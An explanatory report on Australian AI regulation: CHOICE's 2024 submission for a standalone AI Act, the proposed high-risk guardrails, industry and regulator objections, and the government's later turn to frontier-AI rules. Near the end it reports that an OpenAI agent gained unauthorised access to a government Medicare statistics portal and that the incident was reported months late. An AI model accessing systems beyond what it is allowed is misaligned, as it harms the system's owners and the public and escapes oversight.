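# CHOICE's 2024 submission calling for an Australian AI Act

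## What did the government propose in September 2024, and who is CHOICE?

The Australian consumer group CHOICE made its submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, on 4 October 2024. CHOICE asked the federal government for a single AI Act covering the whole economy, an AI Commissioner to enforce it, and changes to consumer and privacy law. The government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but it dropped that proposal in December 2025. In November 2026 it announced binding rules and a regulator, but only for companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

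CHOICE was responding to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a paper in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI where it could do serious harm.

### CHOICE and its 2023 position

CHOICE is the public name of the Australian Consumers' Association, a not-for-profit company in Sydney that has worked for consumers for more than sixty years. It has about 130 staff, according to its *Modern Slavery Statement 2025–2026*. They test products, publish reviews and investigative journalism, and campaign for changes in the law.

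CHOICE gets most of its money from its members, who numbered just over 203,000 at the end of June 2025. Its *Financial Report* (2025) puts total revenue for the year to that date at A$24.2 million, of which A$19.1 million came from membership. Brands whose products do well in its tests paid A$1.3 million to display the "CHOICE Recommended" logo, and outside clients paid another A$0.7 million for testing. CHOICE says that no business can influence its results, and it names its commercial partners where possible. Amazon, which also develops AI, is one of its retail-link partners, but commissions from all such links came to about A$136,000, roughly half a per cent of revenue, so the AI industry has little financial influence over the group. The federal government, which CHOICE was lobbying, is also a paying client. CHOICE's *Annual Review 2023–24* (2024) records a three-year government contract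 to monitor grocery prices.

CHOICE's interest in AI came from its investigations of how companies treat customers. In CHOICE's *Australians to get 'guardrails' for safe AI use*, campaigns adviser Rafi Alam pointed to algorithms that raised prices based on customers' age and sexuality, and to facial recognition that businesses can use to monitor and discriminate against customers.

By August 2023 CHOICE was calling for an economy-wide AI law that would sort uses of AI by risk and restrict or ban the dangerous ones. This was the main recommendation of eight in CHOICE's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a reply to the department's first discussion paper. The law would also require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. An AI Commissioner, possibly within an existing regulator such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, would enforce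 it with civil and criminal penalties.

CHOICE wanted this commissioner to be able to intervene in a market before a court had ruled. It modelled this power on one already held by the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which can temporarily ban a credit product likely to cause significant detriment to consumers. Businesses running high-risk systems would also have to give the commissioner an impact assessment, with details on a public register. Alongside the new law, CHOICE sought privacy reform, a digital ombudsman to take complaints, and changes to the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) that would add a general safety duty and ban unfair trading.

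CHOICE argued against relying on each sector's own law because new kinds of business, such as financial technology firms, may not fit the existing sectors, and because a company can design its practices to stay outside a sector's definitions. That is plausible, but CHOICE cited no AI company that had done this. Its evidence of bad faith came from other technology companies, including Uber, which launched in Australia knowing its service was illegal.

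### From discussion paper to proposals paper

According to the department, the overwhelming view in submissions to its 2023 consultation was that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, published in 2019, was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released an interim response on 17 January 2024. In his announcement, which the Consumers' Federation of Australia reprinted as *Government Considers "mandatory guardrails" for AI Development* (2024), he promised to act on high-risk uses whose harms would be hard to reverse, while leaving most low-risk AI largely unimpeded. He did not commit to a legal form, but iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that the protections might come through changes to existing laws or new AI-specific ones.

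CHOICE welcomed the response in January but was criticising it by March. In CHOICE's *Australians want AI regulation, but the government is falling short* (2024), its consumer data advocate Kate Bower objected that regulating only the highest level of risk would leave everything else to laws with known gaps. She had a new survey of 1,058 households, in which 77% agreed that the government should make businesses assess the risks of AI products before release. The survey statement covered AI products in general, so it lends some support to her objection.

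Meanwhile the government appointed a temporary expert group to advise on mandatory guardrails. Its members had backgrounds in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values. They included the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) by ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. The government then released the proposals paper on 5 September 2024, a date confirmed by the Department of Home Affairs in its *Home Affairs submission*. It released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time, so that businesses could start similar practices before any law required them.

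In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic said the package responded to a public that wanted stronger regulation and businesses that wanted clarity. People had four weeks to reply, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses* page. The Nightly's *Industry Minister Ed Husic flags crackdown on 'risky' artificial intelligence* reports that Husic wanted to move quickly but would not predict whether the new regime would be in place before the election due the following May.

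The department gave two main reasons why existing law was not enough. First, much of it applies only after someone has been harmed, and a person harmed by an opaque system may struggle to prove what happened. Second, many laws bind the business that uses an AI system but not the one that built it. The department wanted ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, and noted that Australia already regulates medicines and medical devices this way.

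### Which AI counted as high-risk

Suppose a software company trains a model to score loan applicants. It sells the model to a lender, which lets the model refuse applications, and later to rental agencies, which use it to rank prospective tenants. In the department's terms, the software company is a developer, the lender and the agencies are deployers, and the applicants are end users. The guardrails would place no duties on end users.

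Whether the guardrails applied at all would depend on six principles. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
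- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those harms. It is there to keep minor uses out.

The loan model would very probably count as high-risk. It could discriminate by race or sex, and the department named access to housing and finance as examples of relevant effects on individuals. A tool that only copied figures from a payslip into the application form probably would not count, since the department classed a similar payroll tool as not high-risk.

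The European Union and Canada had each drawn up a list of high-risk uses, and the EU's includes creditworthiness checks. The department preferred to define high risk by principles, because a list can catch harmless uses and miss new ones, but it asked for views on both approaches. Principles are more flexible but leave businesses less certain about which uses count as high-risk. In *AI Mandatory Guardrails* (2024), the finance industry body AFIA observed that the consultation had singled out credit applications, and asked for a clearer definition of "high risk".

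The test is also somewhat circular. The department listed how well an organisation's existing safeguards worked as a factor that might affect severity. A lender confident in its own checks for bias could therefore have decided that its system was not high-risk, and so avoided the duty to show that those checks worked.

The department treated general-purpose AI (GPAI) separately. It defined GPAI as a model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. A large language model is the usual example. Nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance, and by the time a particular danger is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. So the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, whatever their use.

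The department was not quite consistent about this. Elsewhere in the paper, it described the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models, and asked whether a technical threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations, should identify them. The difference matters because the broad definition also covers small models that anyone can download and adapt. If the lender had built its scoring system on a language model, the model's developer would have had to address the risks of every foreseeable use by its clients, while the lender would have had to address only the risks of its own use.

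### The ten guardrails

The department proposed that organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI must:

1. Set up and publish a process showing who is responsible for compliance.
2. Identify the risks of the system and reduce them.
3. Secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can understand, oversee and override it.
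6. Tell people when AI helps decide something about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when content is AI-generated.
7. Give people affected by the system a way to challenge it.
8. Share information about the system with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the guardrails.

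Each task would fall to whoever was best placed to do it. The software company would have to document its training data, measure the model's performance, explain its limits to buyers, and complete the conformity assessment before anyone used the model. It could withhold trade secrets. The lender would have to train staff to interpret the scores, watch for problems and report them to the software company.

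Guardrails 5 to 7 would affect the applicant most. The lender would have to disclose that AI had contributed to the refusal and run an internal complaints process with a human responsible for it. The lender could still refuse applications automatically. Where live human involvement is impractical, the department asked for a design that lets a person review and reverse the decision later. The guardrails themselves did not provide for compensation, because the department left liability to existing law and to whichever legislative option the government chose.

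The proposal left open who would do the loan model's conformity assessment. The department suggested the developer, a third party or a government body. Self-assessment would be cheaper, but the software company would be certifying its own product. The proposal also left open how far a lender could alter the model before the lender became a developer too. Retraining the model on data from the lender's own customers might be enough to require a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's role.

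### Three ways to make them law

Domain-specific reform (option 1) would write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. For the lender, this would mean changes to consumer credit law, which ASIC would enforce. The department saw three advantages: businesses and regulators already know these laws, a firm working in one sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went.

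The drawbacks of option 1 appear when the model is used outside the lender. States and territories make most tenancy law, so rental agencies might get different duties from the lender's, get them years later, or get none. The software company neither lends money nor lets houses, so it might have no duties either. The department expected inconsistent definitions, slow progress through many separate reviews, and some regulators without the money, skill or inclination to act. Duties could apply before release only where a sector's law already allowed for them. The department conceded that option 1 might need parts of the other options to work fully.

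Framework legislation (option 2) would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single law, which would not bind anyone until Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. The lender would then face the same definitions as deployers in other sectors, but ASIC would still enforce them with its existing powers and penalties. The department liked the consistency, the easier fit with foreign rules, and the reduced scope for companies to exploit differences between laws. It listed covering gaps between regimes as a benefit of option 2, but also listed as a limitation that those gaps would remain. The limitation is more convincing, because a shared definition gives ASIC no new power over the software company.

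A standalone AI Act (option 3), which CHOICE preferred, would impose the duties directly. The software company would have to meet them before selling the model to anyone, and the rental agencies would come under the same rules as the lender. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce the Act where other regulators could not. Credit law could take precedence where it already met or exceeded a guardrail. The department took the idea for this carve-out from Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

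The department listed the benefits of an Act as full coverage, consistent enforcement, one legislative process instead of many, a closer match with the EU and Canada, and a regulator that could build up and share expertise. The drawbacks it listed were the risk of duplicate obligations, the difficulty of coordinating regulators, and the time and resources needed to set up a regulator. The department did not state a preference among the three options, but its analysis leaned towards the Act. It thought good drafting could deal with the first two drawbacks, and only the third had no suggested remedy.

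## What did CHOICE ask for, and do its arguments for an AI Act hold up?

CHOICE supported all six principles and all ten guardrails, asked for stricter versions of both, and chose a standalone AI Act to enforce them. These requests make up the first six of its nine recommendations. Its best argument for an Act is that separate sector laws leave gaps. A regulator that preferred sector laws agreed that an Act would probably close those gaps. CHOICE's claims that an Act would be simpler and would match foreign law are weaker.

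### What the survey showed

CHOICE opened with the survey of 1,058 households that Bower had cited in March, which it ran online from 16 January to 5 February 2024. It set quotas for age, gender and location, covering cities and regional areas in every state and territory, and weighted the answers to match the 2021 census. The shares agreeing with each statement were:

- 80%: businesses should let customers speak to a person if they are unhappy with a decision made by AI;
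- 78%: businesses should have to ensure that an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it;
- 77%: the government should make businesses assess the risks before release;
- 75%: the government should make businesses prevent those risks before release;
- 69%: the government should have an independent third party assess the risks before release.

People clearly liked the idea of checks before release and human contact afterwards. The results do not show support for an AI Act, because none of the five statements mentioned one, and well-enforced sector laws could deliver everything they described. The statements also did not mention any drawbacks, which made them easy to agree with.

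CHOICE also expected guardrails to make AI more valuable to consumers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputed a similar claim about trust. In its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), ITIF argued that once basic rules exist, adding more does not necessarily raise trust, which tends to grow with experience. The survey cannot settle this because it measured what people wanted, not what would change their behaviour.

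The 69% result was relevant to who should carry out conformity assessments, a question the department had left open. CHOICE made no recommendation on it. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, opposed compulsory third-party audits in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no body to enforce them.

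### Principles for high-risk AI, a list for bans

CHOICE agreed with the department that a list could miss future high-risk uses, so it preferred principles. It wanted the principles to cover risks to First Nations people in more detail and to refer to Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Australia has no federal human rights charter, so a principle about human rights has less legal backing there than it would in Canada or the EU. CHOICE hoped that legislated ethics principles would partly make up for this.

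Groups' views on an Act did not determine whether they preferred principles or a list. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, opposed an Act but agreed with CHOICE in preferring principles. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) warned that an incomplete or outdated list gives false certainty. The think tank Per Capita wanted an Act and an AI Commissioner, but its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) asked for a list.

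The main complaint about the principles was that they were vague. AIIA wanted to limit high risk to cases of clear and imminent harm. That test would be more certain, but it probably would not cover the loan-scoring model, since a person wrongly refused credit is rarely in imminent danger. ASIC's submission named credit scoring as a high-risk use, but ASIC could not tell whether the principles would cover it, for example where a score was only one part of the lender's decision. It asked for more detailed rules or guidance. ASIC also raised a problem that CHOICE had missed. A trading firm might correctly judge its own model low-risk, even though many firms using similar models could together destabilise a market.

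CHOICE did want a list of uses that the law should prohibit outright, because a list can target specific practices already known to be dangerous. Governments and regulators could add or remove entries after consultation. CHOICE proposed starting with facial recognition technology, social scoring used to deny services or discriminate, and intentionally manipulative systems, especially those aimed at vulnerable people.

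The combination makes sense because a business can manage risk under a fairly loose definition but needs to know exactly what is illegal. CHOICE's entry on facial recognition isn't precise enough. Taken literally, it would ban unlocking a phone with one's face, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had cited as an example of a use that is not necessarily high-risk.

CHOICE presented its list as aligned with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but Article 5 is much narrower on facial recognition. It bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. These bans don't cover a shop that scans customers' faces for known thieves,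 although the EU classes such identification systems as high-risk.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), a consumer think tank, proposed a better-targeted ban. Its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for a ban on real-time biometric identification, which would cover the shop but not the phone. It also criticised the EU for banning only "purposefully" manipulative techniques, because regulators would then have to prove intent. CHOICE's phrase "intentionally manipulative" has the same problem.

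Manipulation and social scoring were otherwise the least disputed entries. AIIA itself put both on a short "blacklist" of uses it accepted as high-risk.

### General-purpose AI

CHOICE backed the proposal to treat all general-purpose AI (GPAI) as high-risk and suggested banning some uses of it, but gave no reasons of its own. ASIC also backed the proposal, because principles based on foreseeable uses would probably fail to cover these models.

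Industry was divided over including GPAI. The employers' association Ai Group called the inclusion "understandable" in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), but wanted clearer indicators of which models counted. AIIA rejected blanket coverage, pointing to customer-service chatbots and small language models in non-critical uses. The Productivity Commission preferred to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged.

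AIIA's objection is stronger against CHOICE's wording than against the department's. The department proposed to cover GPAI models, while CHOICE referred to GPAI systems. In the department's glossary, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app built on it is a system. CHOICE's version could therefore put duties on many businesses that offer a general-purpose chatbot, as well as the company that trained the model. CHOICE also didn't answer the department's question about a computing threshold, which could have exempted small models.

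### Four additions to the guardrails

CHOICE first asked for details and examples under each guardrail. This was uncontroversial: Ai Group wanted templates and case studies too.

Second, CHOICE asked for explicit duties to consider ethics and rights throughout an AI system's life. It cited Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions fundamental rights in its rules on data. Under such a duty, the company that built the loan model would have to check its training data for effects on applicants' rights as well as for errors. CHOICE did not explain how a regulator would judge whether a company had considered ethics enough.

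The third addition, on company governance, called for clear responsibility at the top of each organisation and for companies to be stopped from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. CHOICE's example was the partnership between the radiology company I-MED and the AI developer harrison.ai. In September 2024, the news site Crikey reported on a leaked email in which harrison.ai blamed I-MED over patients' consent to having their scans used to train AI. CHOICE thought this showed how unclear responsibility can become when one company supplies the data and another builds the system.

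ASIC shared the concern and had a more concrete remedy, a general duty on everyone in the supply chain to keep the system safe. Under a similar existing rule, a licensed financial firm remains responsible for any task it outsources. A shared duty would mean that neither company in a dispute like this one could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

Finally, CHOICE wanted guidelines on when to suspend or shut down a system. A company that only has to reduce risks may never consider whether it should keep running the system. Under CHOICE's proposal, it would have to consider this and justify its decision to regulators and the public. For example, a lender that discovered racial bias in its loan model would have to consider switching the model off while the developer fixed it. CHOICE accepted that the guardrails might already imply this, and it did not say how much harm should trigger a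 suspension.

These additions would create more work for businesses, and CHOICE did not discuss the effect on small ones. Ai Group expected small firms to need compliance staff or consultants, which larger competitors could more easily afford. It asked for grants, simpler reporting and a phased start. It also objected that monitoring duties would tie developers to their customers for longer than a normal sale does. AIIA argued that disclosing training data would expose trade secrets and give deployers little useful information, and that testing a model's outputs would be more useful. Output tests are often more useful to a lender checking for bias, but they cannot show whether a developer had permission to use the data.

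### The case for a standalone Act

CHOICE began from the view that laws protect consumers best when they apply consistently across markets. Uneven rules leave people unsure what rights they have and where to complain.

CHOICE rejected option 1, sector-by-sector reform, for reasons the department had already given: inconsistent rules, slow progress and gaps between sectors. While Parliament worked through the separate laws, people would be protected in some markets but not others.

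CHOICE argued against option 2, framework legislation, saying that an AI Act could supply the same common definitions without leaving gaps in coverage and enforcement. The department's example of a framework law was the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard investigation and enforcement powers that other laws can adopt. CHOICE replied that the 2014 law had brought consistency to existing laws, whereas AI needed new ones. This is a fair distinction in the case of developers, since many existing laws do not bind them.

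CHOICE added that a single Act would be simpler for businesses and consumers, and easier for later governments to update. It named four Australian precedents: the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, the Civil Aviation Act 1988, the Insurance Act 1973 and the Gene Technology Act 2000.

The laws on medicines, aviation and insurance are poor precedents for an economy-wide Act, because each governs a single industry or type of product. A supporter of option 1 could cite them just as easily. The Gene Technology Act is a much closer precedent. It covers genetically modified organisms in farming, medicine and research, and its specialist regulator works alongside those for food and medicines. It also weakens AIIA's warning that an AI Act could lead to more laws on single technologies, such as a "Quantum Act", because Australia has regulated gene technology this way for more than twenty years without giving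 every new technology its own statute. AI is harder to define than a modified organism, though, which limits the comparison.

CHOICE wanted a standalone AI Commissioner to enforce the Act, with adequate funding, civil and criminal penalties, and the power to make rules where appropriate. The commissioner could also advise on keeping the guardrails up to date. In 2023 CHOICE had been willing to place the commissioner inside an existing regulator, but by 2024 it thought AI was complex enough to need a specialist body. CHOICE did not propose a budget or maximum penalties, or say which breaches should be crimes.

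Other consumer groups broadly agreed. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) represents phone and internet users. Its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) supported an Act as a baseline, with extra rules for particular sectors where needed, and a well-resourced independent regulator. CPRC was more guarded, calling the proposed Act a step in the right direction but insisting that the government also strengthen consumer and privacy law, because the EU and Canada already had such protections to support their AI laws. CHOICE also asked for those reforms in recommendations 7 and 8.

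Researchers were split. The Australian Academy of Science backed an Act in *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), while Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, preferred a framework approach in the near term.

### The objections

Industry objected more to the form of the law than to having rules. In a media release on the day the proposals appeared, the AIIA (2024) welcomed the guardrails and urged the government to adopt them before the election. In its submission, it called an Act "too heavy-handed" and supported a narrow version of option 2. This version was weaker than the department's because it would have relied on principles and technical standards "rather than explicit legislation". Ai Group recommended a blend of options 1 and 2, mainly because it thought workplace law needed its own approach. It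 made no specific argument against an Act.

The Technology Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, opposed both an Act and a single AI regulator. In *Time-Consuming and Costly*, Swan (2024), the Sydney Morning Herald's technology editor, quoted the council's argument that a new regulator would be expensive and slow to set up, and would discourage other agencies from building their own skills, leaving expertise "siloed". InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act* reports that the council preferred a body of experts to advise the government.

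CHOICE offered no cost estimate, so it had no answer to the objection about cost. The objection about expertise is less persuasive. ASIC made the stronger version, that an Act might make poorer use of existing regulators' knowledge of their industries. But under the department's design, ASIC would have kept supervising lenders, and the AI regulator would have shared its technical knowledge. Without a central body, each regulator would have to find its own AI specialists. The Productivity Commission replied that governments can choose to fund existing regulators properly, but they can also choose to fund a new one properly.

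Duplication is a more serious problem. ASIC pointed out that lenders must already act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", manage their risks, and belong to an independent complaints scheme. One guardrail was weaker than existing law because it required only "best efforts" in telling people about AI, while financial law prohibits misleading statements outright. CHOICE said only that good drafting would avoid duplication. The department gave a fuller answer by proposing exemptions where sector laws were adequate, but exemptions undermine the claim that an Act would be simple. ASIC also thought another regulator would make it harder for consumers to know where to seek redress.

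The Productivity Commission added that nobody would know the exact scope of an Act until courts had interpreted it, whereas courts have already tested existing laws. It also wanted regulators to compare AI with the realistic alternative rather than with a world free of risk. For example, they would compare a self-driving car to a competent human driver. This is a good test for any guardrail, but it has little bearing on which law should contain it.

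These objections leave open how sector laws would reach the company that built the loan model. AIIA suggested relying on contracts in the short term, but a lender could demand safeguards from the developer only if it had the bargaining power, and a rejected applicant would not be a party to the contract. ASIC favoured options 1 and 2 but conceded that an Act with its own regulator would probably fix gaps in coverage and limits on jurisdiction. That concession is good evidence for CHOICE's main argument, because ASIC had reason to prefer a system that left its own role intact.

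ASIC also asked whether the rules would apply outside Australia, since many developers are based overseas. CHOICE did not address this. An Act could stop an Australian lender from using a model that broke the rules, but an AI Commissioner might struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no Australian office.

### What happened to the foreign models

CHOICE said an Act would bring Australia's approach close to those of Canada and the EU, and warned that the country risked falling behind. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was still a bill, and it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The department had borrowed its carve-outs from this bill, so Australia lost the chance to see how they would work in practice.

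The EU kept its Act but postponed a central part of it, the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

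Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* notes that one reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. This supports AIIA's warning in 2024 that the means of assessing AI systems were not ready. But the guardrails would have needed similar standards under any of the three options, so the delay is an argument for a later start date, not against an Act. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives it more time.

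SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the EU has added a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This supports CHOICE's view that a list of banned uses should change as new dangers appear, although the EU had to amend its Act to add the ban.

These setbacks also complicate the advice of CHOICE's opponents. The Productivity Commission wanted Australia to follow international AI rules instead of writing its own, but with Canada's bill gone and the EU's high-risk duties postponed, there was less settled law to follow.

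## What did the government do with the guardrails?

The government had not decided on the guardrails by the May 2025 election, and in December 2025 it dropped them and chose to rely on existing laws. The frontier AI rules it announced eleven months later would place no duties on the lender in the loan-scoring example or on the company that sold it the model.

### The Senate committee and a new minister

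A Senate select committee had been holding its own inquiry into AI since March 2024. In its final report, published that November, the committee made 13 recommendations, the first of which was a new economy-wide law to regulate high-risk uses of AI. It named option 3 from the proposals paper, the same kind of Act that CHOICE wanted.

The committee also suggested a compromise in which the Act would define high-risk AI by principles and add a list of examples, including general-purpose models. A list that named credit scoring would have settled the lender's position at once. The committee saw law as one of several tools. The Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the report, discussed funding, infrastructure and skills alongside AI-specific laws.

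The recommendations were not binding, and the government went into the election without choosing one of the three options. Labor won, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister.

### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

In an August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission asked the government to pause work on the guardrails and review existing laws for gaps first. Many of the harms that people fear from AI, such as discrimination and unsafe products, are already illegal whatever causes them. The commission therefore wanted the government to fill any gaps by amending existing laws, and to make rules specific to AI only as a last resort, because badly designed ones could discourage businesses from using the technology.

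The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. It thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% in that time, though it said this gain was very uncertain. A 2.3% gain would raise output per hour worked by about 4.3%. Australia produces roughly A$2.7 trillion a year, and 4.3% of that is about A$116 billion.

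The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what the guardrails would cost. To weigh the guardrails against it, the government would have needed to know how much AI use they would prevent, which the figure doesn't show. The guardrails would not have restricted most low-risk AI, so a large part of the gain would have been unaffected. The figure also doesn't subtract harms such as wrongly refused loans, which may not show up in economic output.

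The argument for checking existing law first is reasonable and does not depend on the number. But in its 2024 paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already identified some of the gaps in that law. A further review could have measured them more precisely, but they would stay open in the meantime.

### The National AI Plan

The government announced on 25 November 2025 that it would set up an AI Safety Institute, which would begin work in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). Five days later, The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported that there would be no separate AI law. The Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December.

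The plan's safety chapter, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, gives several reasons for relying on existing laws. Most of these laws are technology-neutral, so they apply to a harmful act whether or not AI was involved. They are already enforced by regulators who know their own sectors. The government also thought it could respond faster by changing particular laws as problems appeared, and that clearer guidance on the current rules would help businesses unsure of their liability. It promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

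The strongest of these reasons is expertise. ASIC understands lending far better than a new AI regulator would, and ASIC had made much the same point in 2024. The claim about speed is weaker, because the department had warned that reforming laws one sector at a time would be slow, and under the plan nobody has to act until a regulator notices a gap and reports it. The government also did not explain how technology-neutral laws would reach developers.

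Another criticism, made in the Otago Daily Times commentary *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, was that the plan responded to fears about jobs with retraining rather than protection for existing conditions. The commentary also cited recent scandals in which businesses seemed keen to cut labour costs with AI without necessarily maintaining the quality of their service. The guardrails would have required businesses that moved high-risk decisions to AI to give customers a way to challenge those decisions.

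Voluntary guidance replaced some of the abandoned duties. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, reduced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard to six practices covering accountability, impact assessment, risk management, information sharing, testing and human control. In December it added a guide to labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. A lender that follows this guidance would do much of what the guardrails would have required, but the law does not require lenders to follow it.

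### An institute without powers

The government answered the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) gave the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, less than a third of CHOICE's annual revenue.

The institute works on both "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build models and what the models can do, and "downstream" harms to the people affected by their use. It tests frontier models, shares its findings with ministers and regulators, and works with similar institutes abroad. It could help ASIC understand why a loan model was biased, but it "will not be a regulator", so any penalty would have to come from ASIC or another body with legal powers.

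In its response, the government did not directly answer the recommendation for an economy-wide Act. It grouped the committee's 13 recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and dealt with this one alongside six others in a part on safety and regulation. There it called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential but said established laws would remain the foundation. It cited laws on privacy, online safety, corporations, consumers, workplaces and discrimination as examples of comprehensive coverage. In practice this was a refusal, though the government never explained why it disagreed with the committee.

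One proposal in the response resembled the guardrails. The Attorney-General's Department is developing a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, with safeguards and transparency requirements. It follows the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The framework would cover automated government decisions, such as cutting someone's benefit, but not those made by private companies, such as a lender refusing a loan.

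### From data centres to frontier models

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to design them. In the accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised rules for large data centres and strong copyright protection for artists and journalists. Data centre operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their demand when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently.

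In his speech, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) regretted that the world had not acted on social media a decade earlier. He said that until then the government had dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He cited civil aviation and genetics as technologies for which earlier governments had coordinated their approach. CHOICE had used laws on the same two technologies as precedents for an AI Act, but Albanese used the two examples to justify a coordinating office. He said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk because that could drive investment away.

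Albanese's argument for early action would support guardrails for loan models as well as data centres. The government treats the two differently partly because it has leverage over a company planning a large data centre, but not over one that sells a small scoring model from overseas. Albanese pointed out that AI companies need land, energy and computing power, which lets Australia set terms before they build.

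State and territory leaders endorsed national standards on 26 August. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* noted that the planned law would include conditions on AI training, but that it was unclear what these would be. A three-week consultation began on 18 September. *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), listed energy, water, community engagement and skills among the topics, but not safety. However, PM&C's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), had a chapter on conditions for AI training, which included safety and security.

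The proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and companies training AI on a large scale in Australia. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that those companies would have to meet binding safety and security requirements and report certain AI incidents to the government. The training conditions would apparently not have applied to a developer that trained its models abroad and sold access to them in Australia.

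That limit soon looked too narrow. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not report this until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations.

### The regulator announced in November 2026

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that they would apply to all such companies operating in Australia, so they would no longer depend on where a company trained its models. According to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, companies would have to:

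- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- notify the government of incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards and technology change.

Independent assessment is stricter than the 2024 proposal, which left open whether developers could certify their own products. It is not yet clear who would choose the assessors, or whether a company would have to wait for their findings before releasing a model. If it could release first, the assessment might find a danger only after the public had already been exposed to it.

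The notification duty is the most direct response to the Medicare incident. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of "misaligned" behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Reports of misaligned behaviour matter because a model can behave dangerously without breaching anyone's security. With prompt reports, the government would have learned about the portal months earlier, but the reports would not have prevented the access. Prevention would depend on the security controls and risk duties.

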